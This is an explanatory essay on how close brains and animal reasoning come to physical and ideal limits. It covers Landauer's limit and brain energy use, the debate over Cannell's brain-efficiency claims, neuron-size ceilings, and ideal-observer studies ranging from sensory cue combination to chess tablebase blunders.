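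*Outperforming hummingbirds' load-lifting capability with a lightweight hummingbird-like flapping-wing mechanism* describes a device that flaps 40 times per second, compared with 56 for a rufous hummingbird lifting its maximum load. Lifting more than a hummingbird shows that a flapping machine can deliver more power, but doesn't show how efficiently it uses energy.

Robots the size of insects have come close to insects' efficiency. In 2019, Noah Jafferis and colleagues at Harvard flew a four-winged robot that weighed 259 mg with its electronics and used 110–120 milliwatts. They reported that it produced as much thrust per watt as a bee. But the robot got its power from bright lamps shining on solar cells. Lynch, Gravish and colleagues (2022) note that robots of this size need lasers or high-wattage lights to fly without a wire. Insects can carry enough energy to fly for long periods, even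 though their muscles waste 90% of their fuel, because fat holds about 40 times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium battery.

### What stops flight from improving

Physics allows better flight muscles, and the hawkmoth's thorax could return more energy if it were stiffer. Aerodynamic efficiency is the closest to a physical limit, since the fruit fly is within a factor of four of a bound that ignores viscosity. The real gap could be much smaller, but nobody seems to have calculated the least power that any device of the fly's size would need in viscous air, whatever its shape or motion.

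The evidence for a component limit, the best performance possible with an organism's own parts, is stronger. Locust muscles seem to deliver about as much power as they can, and hovering insects move their wings in nearly the most energy-efficient way those wings allow. Berman and Wang's search covered many different strokes, so it gives better evidence than a comparison with slightly altered strokes would.

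Nobody has tested whether the insect as a whole is at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. A test would require varying the muscles, thorax and wings together and deciding how much extra energy use better control would justify. The answer seems to differ between species, since hawkmoths give up efficiency for agility and silkmoths appear to do the opposite.

Such trade-offs fit Cannell's claim that evolution produces designs in which no trait can improve without another getting worse. But the fruit fly shows that this implies little about physical limits, because a design could meet Cannell's standard and still use forty times the minimum power. Likewise, the brain could be the best compromise available to evolution and still be far from the physical limits on reasoning.

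## Which physical limits could apply to thinking

Photon noise can limit vision because all seeing starts with light. Reasoning has no such common signal. Planning a journey and checking a proof use different evidence, much of it from memory, and no single formula gives the best possible score on both tasks. But both depend on a brain that uses energy, sends signals at a limited speed and has to fit inside a head. People have argued from each of these physical constraints that human brains are close to the best possible.

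### The least energy for erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. A bit can be 0 or 1 before it is erased, but afterwards it is always 0, so two possible states of the device have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings must gain states, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum heat per bit is the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

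Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only the 32-bit sum erases 32 bits, which must release about 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat. A real chip uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for the addition, 200,000 times as much. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching the numbers from memory takes 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

The limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that kept all its intermediate results, and cleared them by running its steps backwards, could in principle give off almost no heat. Few physicists expect anyone to build one. David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computing, says his field regards this "reversible" computing as a non-starter (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

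The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) puts the share in infants closer to 50%. In an adult it comes to about 20 watts. If a brain spent all of this on erasing bits at the Landauer limit, it could erase

20 W ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If each arithmetic operation erases at least one bit, a device running on the brain's power can't perform more than 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is far more than the brain seems to need. Joseph Carlsmith, in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, his estimates based on how neurons and synapses work range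 from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

### What the brain spends

Neurons connect at synapses, where one cell usually releases a chemical that changes the voltage of the next. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell counts about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses in an adult brain, each passing on a signal about once every two seconds. That makes 10¹⁴ signals per second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts among them gives 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, about 70 million times the Landauer limit.

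Measurements of fuel use also suggest that synapses use far more energy than the Landauer limit. According to *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, every second. One molecule of ATP supplies roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or 28 times the Landauer limit. At one event every two seconds, each event uses 9 to 16 million times the limit.

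These figures don't account for how much information an event carries. In the blowfly's eye, sending one bit across a chemical synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP, while sending it as electrical pulses takes 1 million to 10 million.

| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1 |
| Sending one bit across a blowfly synapse | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 300,000 |
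| One synaptic event in the primate cortex | 3–5 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 9–16 million |
| One synaptic event, sharing out the whole brain's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹³ J | 70 million |
| Sending one bit as electrical pulses | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² J | 30–300 million |

Most of the energy used for thinking goes to moving information. Levy and Calvert estimated in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021) that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for sending signals over long distances. The split is uncertain, since their earlier paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts. In both papers, a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy.

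Levy, Berger and Fleidervish had already looked for a single step that uses energy more efficiently. In *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (2014), they started with a simplified neuron that must raise its voltage by 16 millivolts before it fires, which takes 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each pulse carries 6 bits, the energy per bit is more than 15 million times the Landauer limit, and they thought that leaks and inhibitory signals would raise it another hundredfold.

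They then compared one synaptic event with the cell's thermal noise. Heat makes the voltage of a neuron with capacitance C fluctuate by about √(kT/C), which is 3.8 microvolts for their cell. If 5,000 events supply the 16 millivolts, each supplies 3.2 microvolts, about as much as the noise. They proposed that the last few events before the cell fires use close to kT ln 2 of energy per bit. This is a hypothesis about one brief step, and they calculated that communication accounts for 99.998% of the energy.

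Nerve cells can also be energy-efficient relative to what their components allow. The energy a fly's light-sensing cells use per bit falls by a factor of 3 to 10 as the light gets brighter, then levels off in daylight. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* gives this as evidence that the cells work near their minimum energy per bit in daylight. That minimum is a component limit, far above Landauer's limit.

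A 2026 estimate contradicts all of this. Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics modelled groups of neurons whose shifting electrical patterns store and process information. They concluded that the brain computes at only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. The result comes from simulating a theory about how neurons might encode information, and nobody has shown that the brain uses that code, though Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* presents it as a finding about real brains. The figure also depends heavily on what the model counts as computation. Ma and Guo estimate that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Even at that rate, a brain running on 20 watts would use about 1,100 times the Landauer limit per operation, so a ratio of 1.26 requires each operation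 to erase about 850 bits.

Estimates of how much information a nerve pulse carries depend heavily on how bits are counted. *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* applies Landauer's principle to the energy in a single pulse and finds that it could carry at most about 490 billion bits, whereas Levy's team assumed that it carries 6.

### The dispute over noise, precision and wires

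By these measurements, the brain uses millions of times more energy than it must. Cannell doesn't dispute that the brain uses far more than kT ln 2 per operation, but he argues that any practical machine would too. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what a conventional machine of its size could achieve.

One reason Cannell gives is noise. An electronvolt (eV) is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the Landauer limit is about 0.02 eV. According to Cannell, a switch that uses only this much energy gives the wrong answer about half the time, which makes it useless. He puts the error rate at 1% for 0.1 eV and takes about 1 eV as the energy needed for a reliable bit. In a 2023 reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum user called DaemonicSigil objected that a device needs this energy to hold a bit steady, but that a well-designed device could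 recover most of it when erasing the bit. Cannell answered that reaching the Landauer limit would take almost unlimited time, and that no ordinary computer recovers the energy.

Another possible limit is precision. Cannell thinks of a synapse as multiplying an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, with an accuracy of up to about 8 bits, or 256 distinguishable levels. The synapse does this by letting ions through, and the number of ions varies at random, much like the number of photons in a dim flash. If about 100,000 ions cross, the number varies by around 316, or one part in 316, which is just precise enough for 8 bits. DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's minimum for one such multiplication at about 6,000 eV, over 300,000 times the Landauer limit. But the multiplication could be digital, and erasing the 16 bits in two 8-bit numbers takes only 0.32 eV at the Landauer limit.

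The longest argument was about how much energy wires need. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and says each tile must dissipate at least the minimum energy for one bit as the signal passes. He calculates that sending one bit a millimetre therefore takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), and that the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. DaemonicSigil replied that moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without dissipating energy.

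Another forum user, who found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't judge it, offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which drew over a hundred technical comments. Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, gave the example of a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals travel so fast that the voltage rises at practically the same time everywhere along the wire. The wire therefore doesn't hold a row of separate bits, and there is no reason for each nanometre to use energy copying one.

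The contest also produced a counterexample. A 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses about 0.9 watts as heat over 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable, and the rest is strong enough, compared with thermal noise, to carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure.

In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser, a self-described layman, wrote that he had started out sympathetic to Cannell but become much more sceptical, and that the tile model "seems likely invalid". The best argument for Cannell's formula is that it roughly predicts how much energy real chips use in their wires, but this could reflect the usual limits engineers face on voltage, space and cost. The cable shows that the formula isn't a law of physics. However, the cable is about two centimetres thick,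 far too thick for a brain's wiring, so very thin wires may still use about as much energy as Cannell says.

Cannell and his critics mostly disagree about whether a device must turn the energy of each signal into heat. Brains and present-day chips do, and in the comments Cannell agreed that he should always have specified "conventional" computers. For those computers, he makes a good point against Yudkowsky's factor of a million. He estimates that wires account for about 90% of energy use, so eliminating their losses would save only a factor of ten, and the rest of the million would require reversible computing throughout. Cannell's limit therefore applies to components in machines with irreversible switches and ordinary wires. It may be a good guide to the next few generations of hardware, but it can't show that the brain is near a physical limit.

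### Speed

Axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's pulses, transmit them at up to about 100 metres per second. Light is three million times faster, and signals in a chip's wires travel at roughly half the speed of light. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second.

Cannell thinks that brains are slow because running faster takes more power. In his model, a brain-like device that uses 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second would use 10 kilowatts at a million cycles, and 10 megawatts at a billion. A device with a fixed power supply can therefore have a large, slow memory or a small, fast one. Cannell argues that the large, slow memory is better for an animal that has to learn from a lifetime of experience, which could explain why evolution never produced a fast brain. But power stations can supply digital minds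 with far more than 10 watts, and Cannell expects raw speed to be their largest single advantage.

Speed can also limit which methods of thinking are possible. People recognize a complicated scene within 0.1 to 1 second, and each step of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain has time for only 10 to 100 steps in a row. Cannell sees this as evidence that the brain's circuits use nearly the fewest steps possible. A commenter on his essay pointed out that a method with 1,000 steps in a row might need much less total work, but evolution could not have used it because neurons are too slow. The commenter compared this to a computer calculating a sine, which requires an enormous table of answers if it has two clock cycles but almost no memory if it has 200.

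### Size and heat

A smaller brain would have shorter wires, which would save time and energy. Cannell estimates that the same machinery could fit into a brain about a tenth as wide, and attributes the difference in size to heat. He calculates that 10 watts spread over a surface of 0.01 square metres is about as intense as sunlight. In a brain a tenth as wide, the intensity would be 100 times higher, and his formula gives a temperature of around 1,180 kelvin, above the melting point of aluminium.

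That formula describes heat loss by radiation, but a brain loses its heat mainly to blood. About three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through the brain every minute, and carrying away 20 watts of heat warms the blood by only about 0.4 °C.

A commenter on the 2023 reply argued that shrinking a brain might not change its temperature. If every dimension halves, the wires are half as long and produce half the heat. The surface is a quarter as large, so twice as much heat crosses each square millimetre, but it has half as far to travel, so the two effects cancel. Cannell objected that each litre of coolant can absorb only so much heat, and that a smaller brain has less room for coolant to flow through. Neither tested their argument on real tissue. Even if Cannell is right about blood, a machine could use a colder or faster-flowing coolant.

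### The case that neurons are near their ceiling

Even if physics leaves so much room, human brains might still be close to a biological ceiling, a level of reasoning that no brain made of neurons can exceed. Douglas Fox argued for such a ceiling in a 2011 Scientific American article. He described several ways brains could improve and argued that the drawbacks of each soon outweigh its benefits.

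The simplest way to increase a brain's capacity for thinking is to add neurons. A brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, according to *Information Thermodynamics*, a review of the physics of information in the brain. Doubling the number of neurons in a human brain would therefore take another 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day. That would have been a serious burden when people often went hungry, but it is about a sixth of what an adult eats today. Some animals already have more neurons than we do in the cortex, the part of the brain people use most for reasoning. Cannell cites a count of about 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, compared with about 20 billion for humans. A cortex with more neurons than ours is therefore possible, but adding neurons isn't enough to produce human reasoning.

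The next problem Fox describes is that neurons in larger brains are usually larger and further apart. When a rodent species has twice the brain mass of another, it has only about 60% more neurons. A rodent with 100 billion neurons, the number Fox gives for humans, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms by this rule. In 2007 Jon Kaas and his colleagues at Vanderbilt University found that primates don't follow the rule. An owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many neurons. A biologist who had studied only rodents could easily have mistaken their pattern for a limit on all brains.

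Larger brains also need longer connections. Doubling the width of an axon doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. If a brain became twice as wide and its signals still had to cross it in the same time, they would have to travel twice as fast, so each axon would have to be four times as thick. Each axon would also be twice as long, so it would use eight times as much energy. Real brains have slower signals instead, or divide the work among regions with few long connections between them. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski told Fox that thickening the bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain to keep the crossing time the same would push the halves apart and cancel any benefit.

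Evolution has reduced the need for wide axons. Many long axons have a fatty coating, myelin, that speeds up signals without requiring as much extra width. *Making BREAD*, a review of how AI could borrow from biology, notes that these coated fibres make up about half of the human brain and use less energy than the rest. They connect regions that are otherwise sparsely connected, so any two neurons are only a few connections apart. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that larger brains probably give up some computing power to save space and energy. This compromise could shift if food were plentiful or better reasoning became more valuable.

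Variation between people suggests that the compromise still leaves room for improvement. Fox reports a 2009 study in which people with shorter paths between brain regions tended to have higher IQs, and another study, of 29 healthy people, in which those with the most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. Both studies found correlations, and the second was small, so they can't show that rewiring a brain would improve reasoning.

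The strongest evidence for a limit concerns the thinnest axons. An axon carries a pulse by opening ion channels, which are proteins like those in the ear's hair cells. Heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. In a thick axon one stray opening makes no difference, but Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel can set off a false pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false pulses per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Channels that are harder to open would open by accident less often, but would use more energy.

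Laughlin describes these axons as "pretty close to the physical limit", but this is a component limit, because it comes from the channel proteins. It prevents a brain from packing in ever thinner axons, but not from having more axons of the present width or using them better.

Fox's last argument is that evolution seems to have settled on one design. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist in Bremen, told him that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. Their last common ancestor lived about 600 million years ago, which suggests that the arrangement is hard to improve. But all these animals have circuits made of similar cells, and evolution changes those circuits in small steps. The animals could have reached the same limit set by their cells, or similar designs that small changes can't improve. Either way, a machine with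 a different design might do better.

Under each of Fox's trade-offs, a better brain needs more resources. The only fairly sharp limit is on how thin axons can be, because thin axons are noisy. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

### Why a limit on energy or speed doesn't limit quality

Suppose two people look for a name in an alphabetical list of a million. One checks the names in order and needs 500,000 looks on average. The other opens the list in the middle, sees which half must contain the name, and repeats this with that half, which takes at most 20 looks. Even if each look uses the least energy that physics allows, the first person uses about 25,000 times as much energy on average. With only enough energy for 20 looks, the second person always finds the name, but the first almost never does.

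Landauer's principle sets the same minimum energy for erasing a bit whether the bit belonged to a proof or to a mistake. The brain's gap of 10⁷ or 10⁸ from that minimum therefore doesn't mean that reasoning could be that many times better, and a brain that ran at the Landauer limit could still reason badly.

Energy does limit how fast problems with no shortcut can be solved. Checking all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities would take about six years at 7 × 10²¹ checks per second, and about 40 million years at 10¹⁵. For most problems people care about, nobody knows the minimum work required. One commenter on the 2023 reply said they had no idea how many bit flips it takes to behave like an ideal reasoner. Wolpert thinks the brain's high energy use is a reason to presume that evolution made it thermodynamically efficient, but he calls scientists "basically clueless about how the brain's computation works",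 so they can't yet state the problem precisely.

The energy budget also isn't fixed. Our ancestors' brains had to run on the food they could find, but a machine can use a thousand times as much power. A commenter on Cannell's essay compared this to flight, where a bird may travel further per calorie but a plane burning cheap fuel still crosses the Atlantic faster. Cannell replied to similar objections that computation consists of energy, so the cost of energy will determine when human-level machines become affordable. This is a reasonable point about timing and price, but it doesn't limit how well a more expensive machine could reason.

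People also differ much more in how well they reason than in how much energy their brains use. Another commenter pointed to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain presumably used about as much power as anyone else's. Cannell doubts that von Neumann was orders of magnitude more productive, and attributes the differences between people to small differences in their brains that years of learning amplify. If so, learning can greatly change how well a brain reasons while hardly changing how much power it uses.

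Cannell's essay explicitly leaves out most of what people mean by good reasoning, including the methods they use to discover theories of physics or think about investments, because culture changes those methods quickly. His evidence that the brain's algorithms are efficient comes mainly from vision, but he argues that it extends to other abilities because the cortex uses similar circuits for all of them.

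His essay comes closest to measuring quality when he discusses how much evidence a learner needs. He estimates that an older person has taken in about 10 billion words, while GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 100 billion and still fell short of people. This shows that people learned more from each word than one early model did. Finding out how close people come to the best possible would require calculating what an ideal reasoner could conclude from the same evidence.

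## How people score against the best possible reasoning

Nobody seems to have calculated what an ideal reasoner could conclude from everything a person sees and reads in a lifetime. Psychologists have calculated this for much smaller problems, in which someone weighs a few uncertain clues and chooses an answer. Two opposing views can find support in the results. In a preview of one of Bialek's lectures, the reporter Tom Beal wrote that the brain's handling of sensory signals is evidence that it works "at the very limits of its physical ability", while MIRI calls people very far from optimal.

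The bounds in these studies come mostly from probability theory, and each is a hard ceiling for its one task.

### Combining sight and touch

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked four people to compare the heights of virtual ridges, about 55 millimetres tall, by sight, by touch or by both together. A display showed each ridge as a pattern of dots, and motorized devices pushed back against the person's finger and thumb. This setup let Ernst and Banks make the picture noisier, or make the ridge look a few millimetres taller than it felt.

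Suppose that sight alone gives the height with a typical error of σ₁ and touch alone with an error of σ₂. The best strategy is to average the two estimates, weighting each by 1/σ². The error that remains is

σ = √(σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)).

If sight and touch each have an error of 4 mm, the best combined error is 2.8 mm. If noise triples the error of sight to 12 mm, the best strategy gives touch nine-tenths of the weight, and the combined error is 3.8 mm.

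Ernst and Banks measured each person's error with sight alone and with touch alone, then used the formula to predict how people would combine the two. As the picture got noisier, people shifted from sight toward touch by about the right amount, and their errors using both senses were about as small as the formula allows.

This is good evidence that people weigh two senses well, but the test is lenient. Someone who ignored the worse sense completely would still have an efficiency of at least 0.5, and someone who split the weight 70 to 30 when it should have been equal would score 0.86. The bound also takes the noise of the eyes and fingers as given, so it doesn't show whether better senses are possible.

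### Adding up clicks

Reasoning often requires adding up evidence over time. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* describes a task that tests this in rats. A rat hears two streams of randomly timed clicks, one from each side. When the clicks stop, the rat gets water if it turns to the side that had more, so a rat that counted perfectly would never be wrong.

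Bingni Brunton, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody gave tasks of this kind to rats and people in 2013. Because they knew when every click occurred, they could tell different sources of error apart. Noise in the memory of the running total would make errors grow with time even when few clicks arrived, while errors added by each click would depend on the number of clicks. In the model that fitted best, the memory was noiseless in both species, and most of the errors came from taking in new clicks.

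Two years later, Brody's laboratory reported worse performance with flashes of light. Scott, Constantinople and colleagues (2015), in *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, found that the error in a rat's estimate of the number of flashes grew in direct proportion to the number. Independent errors partly cancel, so four times as many flashes should only double the total error. When the error instead grows in proportion, extra flashes don't make the estimate any more precise in relative terms. A rat with this kind of error is not an ideal observer, even if it remembers its running total perfectly.

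A harder version of the click task tests whether animals forget at the best rate. The side with more clicks can switch at any moment, so old clicks become misleading and should count for less. The best rate of forgetting depends on how often the side switches and how noisily the listener hears each click, since noisier clicks are weaker evidence and call for a longer memory. Piet, El Hady and Brody (2018), in *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment*, found that rats forget at the best rate when that rate is calculated to include their sensory noise. The rats also changed how fast they forgot when the team changed how often the side switched.

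Earlier studies had found that people also discount old evidence, but not at the best rate. These results don't establish that rats reason better than people, because the tasks differed, and a calculation that left out sensory noise would have given the rats a different target.

### Noticing that the odds have changed

Bialek's 2005 lecture slides, *More perfect than we imagined*, list examples of performance close to limits set by physical principles, including photon counting and learning in an uncertain environment. The evidence for the learning example is a 2001 study by Randy Gallistel and colleagues, who let rats press two levers that delivered rewarding electrical stimulation to the brain at random intervals. One lever delivered rewards much more often than the other. Halfway through a session, the relative rates reversed, changing their ratio by a factor of 16.

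An ideal observer can detect such a reversal quickly. Suppose the better lever gives a reward once every 10 seconds on average and the worse one once every 160 seconds. The chance of 50 seconds without a reward from the originally better lever is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, if nothing has changed, and e^(−50/160), or 73%, if the rates have reversed. Fifty seconds without a reward is therefore over 100 times more likely after a reversal.

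The rats mostly finished changing how they divided their time within about one average interval between rewards on the worse lever, or 160 seconds in this example. They did so equally well when Gallistel's team changed the combined rate of reward 16-fold. This is fast, but an ideal detector could be about three times faster, and faster still if it needed less certainty before switching. As with *E. coli*, which Bialek put on the same list, the evidence is that the animal's time is close to the ideal, rather than a measured efficiency.

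Bialek also explains in his slides why a perfect learner would make mistakes here. Someone tracking a coin whose bias drifts must average over many tosses to be sure of the bias, but a long average will miss a recent change. The best average to use can be surprisingly short, so the learner will sometimes see a pattern in random tosses.

### Everyday predictions

In 2006, Tom Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested people's knowledge of the world by asking about 350 students questions such as how much money a film would make in total, given what it had made so far, or how long a man would live, given his age. Other questions covered the lengths of poems, the baking times of cakes and the reigns of pharaohs.

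The best answer comes from Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior (how common each possible answer is) by how probable the evidence would be if that answer were true. Suppose that a film has earned t so far and will earn T in total. Someone who hears about it at a random point in its run is equally likely to catch it at any amount between 0 and T, so the probability of any particular t is proportional to 1/T. If the number of films that earn T falls off as 1/T^γ, the chance that the total will exceed x is

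(t/x)^γ,

and the middle guess, equally likely to be too high or too low, is t × 2^(1/γ). With γ = 1 the best prediction is double the present figure, and with γ = 1.5 it is 1.6 times that figure.

Human lifespans follow a different pattern, because they cluster around an average. The best guess for an 18-year-old's lifespan is close to that average, while the best guess for a 96-year-old's is only a few years beyond 96. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from real records, and the students' typical answers closely matched the calculated ones on most questions. Their answers about pharaohs' reigns followed the right pattern but were too long, as if students knew how reigns vary but overestimated their average length.

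However, these were the median answers of a group. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadi Homaei pointed out in 2008 that a group can be right when its members aren't, because individual errors cancel. They simulated people who each guessed from only two remembered examples, such as two films, and the simulated groups matched the data. The original study therefore shows that students collectively know how long things last, but not that any one student makes the best possible prediction.

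### Errors in the inference itself

According to the results so far, mistakes come mostly from the senses. In a 2016 study, Jan Drugowitsch, Valentin Wyart and colleagues looked for errors that arise later, in the reasoning. People watched sequences of up to 16 tilted, striped patches and decided which of two or three categories each sequence came from. Each category favoured different angles, so every patch gave a little evidence.

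According to the review *Noise in Cognition*, the three possible sources of error have different effects. Sensory noise changes the angle a person perceives, which shifts the evidence for all the categories together. Noise in choosing a response occurs only once, at the end, so it matters less as the sequence gets longer. Noise in the computation disturbs the running score of each category separately after every patch, and accumulates.

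This last kind of noise limits efficiency however much evidence there is. Let s² be the random variation in the evidence from one patch, and c² the variation that the person's own computation adds. Over N patches, both grow in proportion to N, so

efficiency = s² / (s² + c²).

If the two are equal, efficiency is 0.5 after two patches and still 0.5 after 16. According to the review, computational noise explained almost all of the gap between people and the ideal observer. Drugowitsch's team estimated that about two-thirds of the errors in inference were random and the rest came from consistent departures from the best method.

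Researchers can separate random errors from consistent ones by showing people the same thing twice. A person who gives different answers must have internal noise, while the same wrong answer both times suggests that the evidence was misleading or the person's method was biased. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* (White and Burge, 2025) applied this test to judgements of depth. Three observers each answered 10,000 different trials twice. As the depth within the images became more varied, the images accounted for a larger share of the error relative to internal noise. Even a perfect brain would presumably make some of the mistakes caused by the images.

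People also seem unaware of the errors they add. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of a group of striped patches. People adjusted almost perfectly for the difficulty of seeing fainter patches, but failed to adjust for the difficulty of averaging more varied tilts. When the tilts varied more, they were overconfident and made too little use of what they knew about which answer was more common. Someone with an equally noisy brain who knew how noisy it was would do better, so neural noise can't account for the whole gap between people and the best possible reasoning.

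People do not always adjust well to faint images. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* found that both autistic and non-autistic people strayed further from the best decision rule when contrast was low.

In most of this research, people choose between only two answers, which may hide larger losses of information. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more options. Their models suggest that, as in *E. coli*, most of the information the senses collect is lost before the decision.

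### What counts as the best answer

All these scores depend on what the researcher assumes about the person's goals and prior beliefs. In their 2012 article *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that researchers can adjust the assumed prior, goal or noise until an ideal observer matches what people do, and that they rarely check whether a simple rule of thumb would match equally well. In 2018 Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison listed many perceptual tasks on which people fall short of the optimum. They recommended that researchers stop asking whether people are optimal and model what people actually do.

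The objection weakens claims in both directions, because a prior chosen to fit the data makes people look better than they are, and judging them by a goal they don't share makes them look worse. It applies less to studies that left the researchers little to adjust. Ernst and Banks measured the noise of each sense before predicting how people would combine the senses, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors from public records.

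*Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) defines optimal inference relative to a person's own beliefs. By this definition, an addict may reason perfectly from unusual prior beliefs. The definition may help doctors, but it can't measure how far someone falls short of the best possible reasoning, because a person with badly wrong beliefs could get a perfect score.

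A related defence is that people do the best they can with limited brains. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* penalises precise beliefs, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The best strategy is then to multiply the prior by the evidence, as Bayes's rule requires, and raise the result to the power 1/(λ + 1). If λ is 1, someone whose prior and evidence together favour an answer by 9 to 1 will treat the odds as only 3 to 1. This can explain why people's predictions depend too much on the last few events. If it is right, people may be close to a component limit, but the bound set by the evidence is unchanged. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that exact inference about realistic scenes would take more time and energy than a brain has. Its target is a theory of how brains work, but if its argument is correct, people must fall short of the ideal on anything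 complicated.

*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* distinguishes choosing the wrong method from choosing the right one and carrying it out imprecisely. Showing that people follow Bayes's rule establishes only that they chose the right method, and many papers that claimed optimal performance never tested how precisely people carried it out.

### Solved chess endings

Near-optimal results also tend to come from small problems. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* reports that animals came close to the best possible choices in an economic task, but the experimenters had deliberately kept the problems easy enough for the animals to do so. Chess poses harder problems, and nobody disputes its goal.

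Computers have solved every chess position with six or fewer pieces. Programmers worked backwards from finished games to find whether each position was a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, and stored the results in a huge table called a tablebase. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used it to grade moves from real games. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, and they left out positions that were already lost.

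Their data came from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server, which gave 24.6 million decisions, and about a million games by the world's strongest tournament players, which gave 880,000. In the amateur games, each player had only three minutes in total.

The best predictor of a blunder was the share of legal moves that were blunders, β. The blunder rate roughly followed a simple formula,

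β / (c − (c − 1)β),

which describes a player who is c times more likely to pick any given sound move than any given blunder. A player choosing at random has c = 1, and a perfect player has an infinite c. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players, which implies these rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs' blunder rate | Tournament players' blunder rate |
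|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 13% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

Tournament players are therefore good but clearly not perfect. If each decision is independent, a player who faces 20 positions of the last kind will play them all without a blunder only 18% of the time.

The difficulty of a chess position predicted blunders much better than the player's strength did. Anderson and colleagues trained a program to guess whether a player had blundered, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when given only the position, and 55% when given only the two players' ratings. Players rated 2700, among the world's best, blundered more often in positions where 90% of the moves were blunders than weak amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more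 often than weaker ones, even though they had a forced win.

Time pressure explains only part of the shortfall. The amateurs blundered much more often in their last few seconds, but when they had more than about ten seconds left, their blunder rate barely depended on the time remaining. They blundered more on the moves they thought about longest, presumably because they spent longer on positions they didn't understand. These were three-minute games, so we don't know how well the amateurs would play with an hour.

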